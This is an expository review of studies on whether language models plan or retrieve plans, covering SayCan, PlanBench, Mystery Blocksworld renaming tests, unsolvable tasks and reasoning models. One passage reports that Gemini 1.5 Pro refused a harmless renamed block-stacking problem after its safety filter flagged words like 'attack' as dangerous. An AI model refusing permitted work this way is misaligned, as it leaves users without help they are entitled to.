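The first number comes from a language model, Google's PaLM, which scores how likely each label is as the next line of the plan. The second comes from a value function, a separate network trained by trial and error to estimate from the robot's observations whether it could carry out the skill now. If no apple is in view, "pick up the apple" gets a low second number even if it is a sensible next step. The robot performs the skill with the highest product of the two numbers, SayCan adds its label to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until "done" scores highest.

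In a mock kitchen, raters approved the plans for 84% of 101 instructions, and the robot successfully carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. An execution counted as successful if two of three raters who watched the robot agreed that it had done the job.

When Ahn and colleagues removed the value functions and used only PaLM's scores, the share of approved plans fell to 67%. It was 74% when they let PaLM write freely and matched its steps to the nearest skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done. SayCan's lead over these two methods was largest on 11 instructions that tested whether the plan suited the current situation, such as putting a Coke on the counter when the job was already partly done. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% for PaLM's scores alone and 36% for the nearest-skill method. On plainly worded commands like "Move the rice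 chips to the far counter", PaLM's scores alone did as well as the full system, at 93%.

Eleven instructions is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern from a model that retrieves the usual steps. A half-finished job, such as cooking eggs when the pan is dirty, needs a different plan from the usual one. SayCan as a whole did adapt to the situation, but much of that ability came from the value functions. SayCan also picks one step at a time, without checking whether a step that is possible now will block a later one. Ahn and colleagues traced most failures on long tasks to PaLM stopping early, for instance after fetching one of two objects.

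### Using the model's beliefs in a search

Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023), in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, supplied the missing lookahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many possible futures before choosing an action. Their robot had to move objects around a VirtualHome apartment, and the objects' locations were initially unknown. They used GPT-3.5 to estimate where objects were and to suggest next actions. To get the estimates, the program repeatedly queried GPT-3.5 for the possible positions of an object, such as an apple, and turned the answers into probabilities.

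The search begins each imagined run by drawing a position for every object from those probabilities. It then tries actions in the imagined apartment, favouring those that worked well in earlier runs and those that GPT-3.5 suggests, while still exploring actions it has seldom tried. After many runs, the robot takes the most promising action in the actual simulator. If it opens the fridge and finds no apple, the probability of an apple in the fridge drops to zero and the search starts again.

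Zhao and colleagues compared this with GPT-3.5 choosing actions on its own, given the instruction, its past actions and the objects in view. A run succeeded if every object reached its place within 30 steps.

| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| One object, familiar pairing of object and place | 83.4% | 91.4% |
| One object, new pairing | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| Two objects, new combination | 48.2% | 72.6% |
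| Three objects, new combination | 5.4% | 33.6% |

If GPT-3.5 handled each object independently and succeeded with each one 83.4% of the time, it would succeed with three objects about 58% of the time, but it did so only 5.4% of the time. The step limit may explain part of the drop, since one successful run with three objects took 20 steps, which left few for unnecessary moves. Search's success rate also fell a lot with three objects, but far less than GPT-3.5's.

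A fine-tuned GPT-2 gives a clearer sign of retrieval. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 10,000 expert runs, and it succeeded on 81.3% of tasks with familiar pairings of objects and places. Its success rate fell to 41.2% when the objects and places were familiar but the pairings were new. For example, it often failed to put a plate in the fridge after learning to put a plate on the table and a chicken in the fridge. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, lost only nine points.

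Both of GPT-3.5's contributions were necessary. Without its suggestions, the search failed every time because there were too many possible actions to explore. Without its beliefs about positions, success never exceeded 3.2%. Replacing those beliefs with the objects' exact positions raised success with two objects only from 72.6% to 78.5%. The beliefs were good because the apartments were ordinary; according to the supplement to *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, VirtualHome had placed the objects according to common sense. GPT-3.5's beliefs would be much less useful to a robot in a house where things are kept in unusual places, such as apples in a wardrobe.

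The same supplement shows a weakness that comes from the matching method. When asked to move a fork that wasn't in view, GPT-3.5 suggested walking to the fork. The program converted this to the available action that matched most closely, "walk to cutlery knife", and the robot kept repeating it.

The comparison between the two ways of using GPT-3.5 is uneven, because the programmers gave the search the effects of every action, and it used them to compute what would follow. In this system, most of what counts as reasoning happens in the search, and GPT-3.5 supplies knowledge.

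### When a map is easier to store than the routes

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument about when to use a model this way. They distinguish a world model, which describes how things are and what actions do, from a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation. Their argument is that the one with the shorter description should make fewer mistakes on new cases. It rests on a result from learning theory. With m independent training examples, and with probability greater than 1 − δ,

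expected error ≤ training error + √((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m),

where |h| is the length in bits of the description of the learned rule h. If two rules fit the training examples equally well, the shorter one has the better guarantee.

For flights between n cities, a world model is a list of the direct flights from each city. If each city has a limited number of direct flights, the list takes on the order of n log n bits, and a short program can search it for routes. A policy is a table that gives the next stop for every pair of current city and destination, which takes about n² log n bits. With 1,000 cities and ten direct flights from each, the list takes roughly 100,000 bits and the table roughly 10 million.

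To test this argument, researchers asked GPT-3.5 for flight routes between 400 pairs of large cities and 400 pairs of medium-sized ones, and counted a route as correct if every flight in it existed. Asking GPT-3.5 only for direct flights and using a search program to find the route consistently worked better. The advantage was greater for medium-sized cities, which are more numerous, as the argument predicts.

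For a household with n objects, m containers and k rooms, the description length is about (m + n) log(m + k) for the world model and mn log(m + k) for the policy. If the policy has to store combinations of N tasks separately, mn becomes (mn)^N. Sometimes the policy is shorter, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of a tourist itinerary, which takes less space than a full description of every sight in the city.

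They list several caveats. Real training text isn't a set of independent examples, and nobody knows whether a transformer's errors follow the description lengths of these idealised rules. A short description also doesn't guarantee a practical method, since the household world model was useless to the search until GPT-3.5 suggested actions. A further difficulty is that the argument treats a policy as a table of stored answers, but a model could also choose its actions by searching a stored map, and such a policy is hardly longer than the map. The calculation therefore compares retrieving plans with deriving them from stored facts, and gives a reason to expect retrieval to do badly on new combinations. It leaves open which of these a given model does, especially for reasoning models, which can write out their own search before answering.

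According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), many later systems adopted this division of labour. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), for example, used GPT-4o in the same two roles. Kambhampati's own group built a similar system in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023). GPT-4 writes the domain description, feedback in ordinary language corrects it, and a classical planner finds the plan. One of the test domains involved a household robot.

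### Scoring by what happens in the home

Household studies from 2025 and 2026 commonly run the plan and check the result. *STEP Planner* (2025) and *ReAcTree* (2025) measure both whether the whole goal is achieved and how many of its parts are. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a test on 200 problems from VirtualHome and 134 from ALFWorld, another household simulator. The agent gets only the goal and camera images, with no list of permitted actions. When plans are scored by their results, answering "Go to sleep" with "Go to bed" earns credit only if the simulated figure ends up in bed.

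Success rates can look very different as a result. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) required plans in VirtualHome to run without errors and reach the goal. Two models with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 14.4% and 32.5% of tasks, and the paper's proposed method raised these rates to 32.6% and 35.7%. Without this method, the same models scored 40.6% and 58.0% when they only had to break a task into intermediate goals. This fits the view that knowing what a task involves is easier for a model than ordering the actions, but the two tests differ in other ways, and these small models are far behind the current best.

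Larger models have trouble with a different part of planning. *TaskGround* (2026) gave models a prompt containing the complete household scene, which GPT-3 never saw in 2022, and a request that depended on the situation. Planning directly from this prompt was unreliable. Every model, including GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, did better when the system first picked out the relevant objects and worked out what the task required. A model can evidently fail to use facts that are in its prompt, but it may be failing to find the right facts among hundreds rather than failing to plan from them.

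Unexpected things can also happen when a plan is executed. In one VirtualHome task in *PlanU* (2025), the agent has to heat a pancake, and the microwave door fails to open half the time. An agent that recites the usual steps without checking the door will often try to put the pancake into a closed microwave. But it takes little reasoning to solve the problem by trying the door again.

Running the plans instead of having people rate them keeps generous ratings from inflating the scores, but the homes are still familiar, so a model that retrieves could still score highly. ReAcTree also puts records of earlier successful runs into the prompt, which gives the model more to retrieve.

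## Plans checked against a stated domain description

A researcher can avoid lenient scoring by writing the rules into the prompt and checking each step of the answer with a validator, usually VAL for PDDL problems. If the third of ten steps picks up a block while the hand is already full, VAL rejects the plan, however sensible the other nine steps look.

Stating the rules also makes the test fairer. GPT-3 wasn't told which words VirtualHome would accept. When a prompt lists every action, the model's failures can't be blamed on missing that information. Valmeekam and colleagues found that the models they tested this way used only actions from the list. The rules can also include limits that nobody would guess. Valmeekam and colleagues wanted PlanBench to allow such limits, so that a model couldn't succeed just by repeating what its training text said about a domain. The standard Blocksworld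 problems, however, include only the rules people would expect.

### Inside a PlanBench prompt

PlanBench started with two domains, Blocksworld and Logistics. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. For each domain, one program generates random problems in PDDL, and another translates them into English using templates and translates the model's answers back into PDDL for the validator. The full set has about 26,250 prompts and eight kinds of task. Two ask for a plan, either any valid one or an optimal one. The other six test related skills, such as predicting the effects of a plan or repairing it after an unexpected change.

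A Blocksworld prompt begins by describing someone who is playing with a set of blocks and can pick up, unstack, put down and stack them. A dozen sentences then give the rules, which include preconditions (the hand must be empty before it picks up a block) and effects (the hand is then holding the block). A solved example follows, with the starting facts, the goal, a plan with one action per line and a marker for the end of the plan. The prompt ends with a new problem whose plan is left blank. If the program can't extract a plan from the model's answer, the answer counts as wrong.

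The dozen sentences state that putting a block down empties the hand, but not that the block ends up on the table. The PDDL version includes this effect, which matters because the hand can only pick up a block that is on the table. Readers of the English version won't notice the omission, since they know what "put down" means. So even a prompt that sets out the rules relies on some world knowledge.

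### GPT-4 and people on the same problems

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with one solved example in the prompt. These were the results with ordinary names:

| Model | Blocksworld (600 problems) | Logistics (200 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 206 (34%) | 28 (14%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 (6%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Instruct-GPT-3.5 | 54 (9%) | 6 (3%) |
| Instruct-GPT-3 | 41 (7%) | 3 (1.5%) |
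| GPT-3 | 6 (1%) | not reported |

Changing the prompt made little difference to GPT-4's performance in Blocksworld. It solved 210 problems with no example and 214 with an example that showed the state before and after every action. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems, some of them held out for validation, raised the number it solved from 6 to 122, which is only about 20%.

People did much better. Each of 50 participants received the same description, an example and one of the 600 problems at random. Valid plans came from 39 participants, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although nobody had asked for that. The other 11 participants all broke a rule. In a second study, 39 of 49 people working without help succeeded. The problems are evidently easy for people, but we can't infer much from these results about how people solve them, since they know about stacking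 blocks too.

Valmeekam and colleagues took the low scores as a sign of pattern matching. Part of their evidence is that when they changed the example in the prompt, Instruct-GPT-3 failed some problems it had already solved. A general method shouldn't depend on the example. But a model's score on problems it has already solved can only stay at 100% or fall, so some drop was likely whatever method it used.

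Valmeekam and colleagues also used GPT-4's plans as starting points for LPG, a planner that repairs a flawed plan step by step. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. GPT-4's plans were therefore often wrong but close to plans that worked. The researchers compare this to case-based planning, an older technique in which a program looks up a similar past plan and adapts it. The comparison fits, but a model that reasoned and made a mistake or two would also produce nearly correct plans.

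### Scoring with some of the rules switched off

Valmeekam and colleagues looked for what was wrong with GPT-4's plans by scoring them again under looser rules. They borrowed the idea from classical planners, which solve simplified versions of a problem to estimate how far away the goal is.

One simplification ignores everything an action makes false. Taking action a in state s then leads to

s′ = s ∪ add(a),

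so a block that was once clear stays clear, and no step can spoil a later one. Another simplification ignores preconditions, so that any action is possible at any time. With both in force, the order of the steps no longer matters. A plan a₁, …, aₙ passes if

goal ⊆ s₀ ∪ add(a₁) ∪ … ∪ add(aₙ),

where s₀ is the starting state. In the problem with A, B, C and D, the single step "stack A on B" would pass, even though C is still sitting on A.

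About 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans failed even this test. The goals specify which block should sit on which, and the only action that makes "A on B" true is stacking A on B. A plan that fails must therefore omit a stacking step that the goal makes nearly explicit, and bad ordering can't explain the omission. A plan recalled from a similar problem with different blocks would fail this way, but so would a plan from a model that misread the goal or stopped too early.

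### From small examples to taller stacks

Blocksworld problems with up to five blocks, like those in the PlanBench test, are a poor guide to whether a model has a general method. Five blocks can form only 501 arrangements, which give about 250,000 pairs of a start and a goal. Ten blocks can form about 59 million arrangements, which makes the larger problems much harder to cover with stored solutions.

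*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* tested whether models could learn a method from small examples and apply it to bigger problems. In its simplest task, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal gives. The worked examples had two or three blocks, and the 261 test problems had between three and 20.

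| What the prompt added to the problem | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that justify each action from the current state | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of flattening everything and rebuilding | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of building one stack from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

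Accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than learning a procedure, and that worked examples help only when they are extremely specific. The reported results don't fully support the second conclusion. Examples that flatten the stacks and then rebuild them apply to every Blocksworld problem, yet they worked nearly as well as the narrowest examples for GPT-4 and considerably better for Claude 3 Opus.

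The drop on taller stacks is also ambiguous. Building a stack of 20 blocks from the table takes 38 actions. A model that used a correct method and got each action right 98% of the time would finish without a mistake only 46% of the time, compared with 92% for a stack of three. The researchers tried to rule out this kind of explanation with arithmetic. Several models, including GPT-4 Turbo, correctly answered all 118 one-step problems in which two single-digit numbers give a single-digit result. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions made up entirely of such steps. It could evidently do the individual steps, but it could have had a method and failed to keep track of its position in a long expression.

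Reasoning models can solve harder planning problems than earlier language models could. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 standard Blocksworld problems, while Llama 3.1 405B, the best model tested without reasoning training, solved 62.6%. But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had six to 20 blocks and required at least 20 steps. Newer models have since done much better on hard problems. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems in a set chosen for its complexity, and Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models can write valid plans several hundred steps long.

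### Tasks with no solution

Unsolvable tasks are a useful separate test of whether a model reasons or retrieves. Recipes and solved exercises mostly describe plans that worked, so a model that relies on them can offer a plan for almost any request but has few examples of answering that no plan exists. A solver can show that no plan exists only by ruling out every possible sequence of actions or finding a reason why all of them must fail.

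Valmeekam and colleagues made the goals of 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a condition to each. One goal required block C to be on D and D to be on C. o1-preview said that no plan existed in 27% of cases. In 19% it returned an empty plan or just a dot, with no explanation, and in the other 54% it wrote a full plan that couldn't work. Earlier models generally recognised none of these problems as impossible. o1-preview never called a solvable Blocksworld problem with ordinary names impossible.

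The prompt made this test harder than necessary. It required the model to find a plan and answer with only a sequence of actions, so some of the empty answers may have been the closest it could come to answering "impossible". Counting all of the empty answers as correct would raise the score to 46%, which still leaves 54 invented plans.

In one wrong answer, o1-preview counted block A as being on block C because A was on B and B was on C. That is reasonable in everyday English, where the top book in a pile on a desk is also on the desk, but in the PDDL rules "on" means resting directly on another block. The model seems to have used the everyday meaning instead of the stated one, though its written justification may not show how it arrived at the answer.

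*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) made the test fairer by giving models an explicit way to declare a task unsolvable. The models read the rules in ordinary prose, while a hidden PDDL version determined whether each action was possible. Each of the five domains had ten tasks, two of which had no solution. Three domains were classics: Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper, in which a robot carries balls. The other two were new and involved assigning hospital patients to beds and distributing traffic among servers.

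The researchers ran 1,800 episodes with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. None of these is a reasoning model, and all were far behind the best models of 2026. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods they tested, such as asking a model to critique its own draft, were designed for such models.

| | Best result on solvable tasks | Unsolvable tasks recognised, all methods |
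|---|---|---|
| Offline (write the whole plan at once) | 77.5% | 22 of 240 episodes |
| Online (act one step at a time) | 40.0% | 10 of 120 episodes |

The models recognised fewer than 9% of the unsolvable tasks overall. More than half of the offline successes came from a single Gripper task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. On the solvable tasks, the models wrongly gave up in only one of 1,440 episodes. They almost always erred by supplying a plan rather than by giving up, as one would expect if they were retrieving, and here the instructions don't explain the errors.

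The online results are consistent with this. A model could ask for the current state at any time, and its first impossible action ended the episode. Working online shouldn't have made the tasks harder, because the model could still plan everything before acting. Yet the models checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two thirds of the online episodes on solvable tasks ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold. These failures show that the models weren't keeping track of the state on their own.

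One result, however, is weak evidence against the idea that the models were retrieving whole plans. The two new domains were not systematically harder than the three classic ones, although the models' training data probably included many solved Blocksworld problems and few or none about this particular hospital. The evidence is weak because each domain had only eight solvable tasks and a model can infer a good deal about how hospital beds work.

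Newer models do much better on at least one related task. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mazes in which an obstacle blocked every route. DeepSeek-V3.2 recognised 98% of the harder blocked mazes, GPT-5.1 94% and Gemini 3 91%. These models also solved between 86% and 98% of the open mazes, so they weren't just calling every maze impossible. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, identified 80% of the blocked mazes as unsolvable but solved none of the open ones. Mazes involve only one kind of action and are simpler than most planning domains, so the result may not carry over.

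Peng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a mixture of solvable and unsolvable problems. Its rate of detecting unsolvable problems rose from 39% to 88% across all their puzzles and mathematics problems. Models trained without unsolvable examples didn't learn to detect them. This suggests that models supply plans even for unsolvable problems partly because nearly all the problems they train on have answers.

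Failing to notice that a task is impossible doesn't prove that a model retrieves its plans for possible ones. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about parts of planning. Bigger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change, but barely better at judging which facts and actions could ever be reached from the starting state. Recognizing an unsolvable task requires this last skill. A model could therefore apply the stated rules well one step at a time and still miss that no sequence of steps will work.

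Some newer models make the opposite mistake and judge solvable problems unsolvable. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 work through 102 Blocksworld problems one action at a time. It stopped early on six because it judged them unsolvable. At least four of those judgements were wrong, because the same model found valid plans for those four problems when it wrote whole plans instead.

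### What the names still supply

A validator can show that a plan works, but not how the model produced it. In tests by Göbel and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5's correct plans were shorter than a classical planner's on most groups of problems that every method solved, even though the planner had spent its remaining time shortening its own plans. They took this as a sign of recall from training data. But a model with a good general method for stacking blocks could also find shorter plans than a planner with no special knowledge of Blocksworld, so the short plans don't show whether the model recalled them.

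In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models in five domains. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, each solved 63.4% of the problems. Models without special reasoning training did well at moving passengers between floors in an elevator, but every model struggled in a domain about a robot bartender. Goebel and Zips suspect that the elevator problems, or ones like them, were in the training data, but they acknowledge that they can't tell recall from reasoning. The elevator problems may also be easier, since the bartender has to keep track of clean glasses, shakers and which hand is free.

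The names of the actions also help. With no example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 Blocksworld problems when the rules were in English and 106 when they were in PDDL, although the PDDL version is more complete and less ambiguous. If GPT-4 had been working strictly from the rules, that should have given the PDDL version some advantage, though English may simply be easier for a model to read.

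VAL can't detect this kind of help, because the formal rules match the everyday meanings of "pick up" and "stack". With ordinary names, a model may therefore produce a valid plan while relying very little on the domain description, so Valmeekam and colleagues reran the same problems with the names replaced.

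## Renaming every action and object

A renaming test changes the name of every action, property and object in a planning problem but keeps the rules the same. Papers usually call this obfuscation. The renamed problem still includes everything needed to derive a plan from the stated rules, but a model that relies on what people usually mean by "stack" and "unstack" loses most of the information it was using.

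Disguising a planning problem by renaming its objects and actions is an older idea than language models. Drew McDermott made up a "mystery" domain for a June 1998 contest between planning programs, which he describes in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* (McDermott 2000). *AIPS Competitions*, an account of the 1998 contest and its successor in 2000, calls the domain's names for objects and actions "semantically useless". ICAPS's *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998* lists two mystery domains, Mystery and Mprime. Both were disguised parcel-delivery problems.

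Valmeekam and colleagues explain that McDermott wanted to check whether the planners were truly domain independent. A programmer who expected delivery problems could have made a planner look for the word "truck" and switch to a special method. Renaming the actions and objects would defeat that trick without affecting planners that didn't use it. In PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues applied the same check to language models, using renamed versions of Blocksworld and Logistics. The renamed Blocksworld, called Mystery Blocksworld, became the standard renaming test.

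### Why every valid plan survives

Let r be a renaming that gives each name a new one, with no two names ending up the same, and let r(s) be the state s with all its facts renamed. The renamed action r(a) has the same preconditions and effects as a, also renamed. If pre(a) stands for the preconditions of a, then for every state s and action a,

pre(a) ⊆ s exactly when r(pre(a)) ⊆ r(s), and

r((s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)) = (r(s) − r(del(a))) ∪ r(add(a)).

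The first line means that an action is possible in the original problem exactly when its renamed version is possible in the disguised one. The second means that acting and then renaming leads to the same state as renaming and then acting. Applying both lines to each step proves that a plan is valid exactly when its renamed version is. The two problems therefore have the same number of valid plans, and their shortest plans are the same length. Debnath and colleagues use this fact to rename a domain's properties gradually without changing its difficulty.

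The proof fails if the renaming replaces two different names with the same one. Suppose both "clear" and "on the table" became "planet". Stacking A on B makes B no longer clear, so the action would delete "planet B", and B would also stop counting as on the table.

Valmeekam and colleagues used these names for Blocksworld in their 2024 study of o1. Each random string has 16 characters, and the table shows only the first four.

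| Ordinary name | Misleading word | Random string |
|---|---|---|
| pick up | attack | u64y… |
| put down | succumb | kip9… |
| stack | overcome | j4gv… |
| unstack | feast | wio5… |
| clear | province | tv30… |
| on the table | planet | af9t… |
| hand empty | harmony | cql4… |
| holding | pain | a46z… |
| X on Y | X craves Y | b6e9… X Y |

The problem with C on A now starts with "C craves A", "harmony", "planet" for A, B and D, and "province" for B, C and D. The goal is "A craves B". The usual four steps become:

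1. feast C from A
2. succumb C
3. attack A
4. overcome A from B

With random strings, the same plan is wio5 C A, kip9 C, u64y A, j4gv A B. Someone who had never heard of Blocksworld could work out either version of the plan by reading the rules. For example, "overcome A from B" requires "pain A" and "province B", and only "attack A" or "feast A" from another object can produce "pain A".

### Misleading words and random strings

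The two disguises are difficult in different ways. "Attack" and "feast" have meanings of their own, which could mislead a model that relies on them. When Valmeekam and colleagues sent the misleading version to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, it refused to answer, and its safety filter gave a "medium" rating for dangerous content. The words' ordinary meanings evidently still affected the system, though the problem was about stacking blocks. Random strings have no such meanings, but they are long and easy to mix up. A model could interpret the rules correctly and still confuse two strings halfway through a plan.

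The English prompts also differ in more than their names. In ordinary Blocksworld, the rules are written like advice to someone playing with blocks, and they omit one effect of putting a block down. The Mystery prompt lists all of each action's preconditions and effects, including the omitted one. Missing rules therefore can't explain a low score on the Mystery version, although its stiffer format might make it harder to read. The PDDL versions allow a cleaner comparison because only the names change.

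### GPT-4 and the vanishing score

Valmeekam and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4 in 2023. These are the numbers of problems it solved out of 600:

| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, example with the state tracked at each step | 214 | 54 | not reported |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | not reported |
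| PDDL, one example | 75 | 17 | not reported |

Renaming the actions and objects eliminated almost all of GPT-4's success. The wording of the English prompts was probably not the cause, because the number of problems GPT-4 solved from PDDL prompts without an example also fell, from 106 to 3. GPT-3.5 solved none of the renamed English problems and usually answered that they had no solution.

An example made little difference when the names were ordinary but helped noticeably when they were misleading. Part of that gain may be imitation, because an example plan such as "feast, succumb, attack, overcome" also solves some other problems once the objects are changed. A model could solve those by copying the sequence, without understanding any of the four actions.

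GPT-4's plans also became less useful as starting points for LPG, the planner that repairs flawed plans:

| LPG started from | Search steps, Blocksworld | Search steps, Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's plan | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| An empty plan | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| A random plan of the same length | 20.1 | 20.5 |

With misleading names, LPG did slightly better starting from no plan than from GPT-4's. In Blocksworld, the repaired plan differed from GPT-4's by an average of about four insertions, deletions or substitutions, compared with nearly eight in the Mystery version. This is partly because about a third of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans were already valid, compared with 4% in the Mystery version. Even with misleading names, GPT-4's plans were better starting points than random ones, so they contained some information. But if GPT-4 had understood the rules and made only a mistake or two,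 its plans should have needed about the same amount of repair under either set of names.

In another experiment, GPT-4 received VAL's error report on each failed plan and tried again, up to 15 times. It then solved 41 of the 50 Blocksworld problems it had failed, after an average of 3.7 rounds of feedback, and 35 of 50 in Logistics. In Mystery Blocksworld it solved only five of 50, after an average of seven rounds. The real gap is probably larger, because the Blocksworld failures were on problems that were hard for GPT-4, whereas it had failed almost every Mystery Blocksworld problem, including the easy ones.

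The validator's error messages contain the same information in both versions of Blocksworld. If a step fails because block B isn't clear, the validator in Mystery Blocksworld reports that "province B" is false, and the rules specify which actions would make it true. GPT-4 could rarely use that information without the familiar words.

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any planning success these models had was probably due to pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change". For GPT-4, the experiments support the pattern-matching explanation well. The assumption about reasoning is more doubtful, since people also reason less well about unfamiliar material.

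### What o1 changed

By September 2024, the best models without reasoning training had become much better at ordinary Blocksworld and hardly any better at the disguised version. Valmeekam and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's o1 models, with no example in the prompt:

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | not reported |
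| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not reported |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | not reported |

o1-preview's 52.8% attracted the most attention, but o1-mini is the more telling case. It did worse than Llama on the ordinary problems and far better on the renamed ones. If the renamed test were just a harder version of the ordinary one, the two models should have come out in the same order on both. OpenAI had trained o1-mini to write out long reasoning, which is the obvious explanation for its advantage, although the two models differ in many other ways.

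The misleading words had been public since PlanBench appeared, so o1 could have been trained on them. To guard against this, Valmeekam and colleagues generated new random strings and rewrote the prompts with every rule spelled out. o1-preview's 37.3% on these prompts is stronger evidence of reasoning than its 52.8% with the misleading words, because no text about "attack" and "province" could have helped. The gap between the scores might reflect contamination, but it might also arise because the strings are harder to handle or the prompt format was new.

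In a follow-up study a month later, Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar gap in a second domain, Logistics. On 200 problems, o1-preview solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with the names disguised.

o1-preview also took longer when the names were strange. It averaged 40 seconds per problem with ordinary names, 83 with misleading words and 111 with random strings. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second under all three sets of names. The same rules evidently cost o1-preview more work when it couldn't lean on familiar words, so it had been getting something from the names in ordinary Blocksworld, even though it could manage many problems without them.

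o1-preview was also worse at recognising impossible problems when the names were random strings. It recognised only 16% of them, compared with 27% under ordinary names, and wrote a full plan for 79%. It also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, which it had never done with ordinary names. The comparison isn't exact, because only the random-string prompts included an example. Most goals in a blocks problem are achievable, since any pile can be taken apart and the blocks stacked another way. Knowledge of this may be part of what o1-preview lost when the prompts no longer mentioned blocks.

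### Handing over the dictionary

To test whether GPT-4 could plan if it was given the meanings of the strange words, Valmeekam and colleagues added a complete translation to the prompt. They told GPT-4 to think of the objects as alphabet blocks, and explained, for example, that "harmony" is a codeword for an empty hand and "attack" means picking a block up from the table. They also suggested working in ordinary terms and translating the answer back at the end.

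With the translation, GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems, compared with 35% under ordinary names. It closed only a small part of the gap, and helped about as much as the example that tracked the state at each step, which had brought GPT-4 to 9% without any translation.

Valmeekam and colleagues point out that language models translate well. If GPT-4 could combine translating with solving, it should have come much closer to its score on problems with ordinary names, so they take the result as evidence that it couldn't.

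The result is also hard to explain with the simplest version of the retrieval thesis. The dictionary gave GPT-4 the ordinary meanings, so a model that had stored block-stacking plans should have been able to use them again. GPT-4's stored knowledge seems to have helped much less when it had to look up every term than when the problem itself was in familiar words. A fairer test would have had GPT-4 write out the whole problem in ordinary English before solving it, since the prompt only mentioned that translating might help.

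### Twenty disguises for the same blocks

Most studies use one or two sets of new names, which makes it easy to assume that any set would give the same result. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tried 20. They tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, on four-block problems. It solved 96% of them with ordinary names. With the properties renamed too, its scores ranged from 5% to 65%. Here are ten of the 20 sets, with the new names for the actions:

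| Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Solved |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
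| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues think the hardest replacement words for a model are ones that belong together, such as the vocabulary of gardening or a courtroom, because a coherent set of meanings is harder to ignore. The bottom of the table fits that explanation. "Release, grasp, separate, combine" is especially hard because each word means roughly the opposite of the action it stands for.

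The explanation doesn't account for every result, though. The cooking words are just as coherent as the gardening words, and QwQ did five times as well with them. Made-up words such as "flixate" have no meanings to put aside, yet scores with them were slightly lower than with "attack" and "feast". Some failures may also have come from the token limit rather than the words. QwQ's reasoning on the "attack" version averaged about 16,000 tokens, and the experiment cut it off at 24,576.

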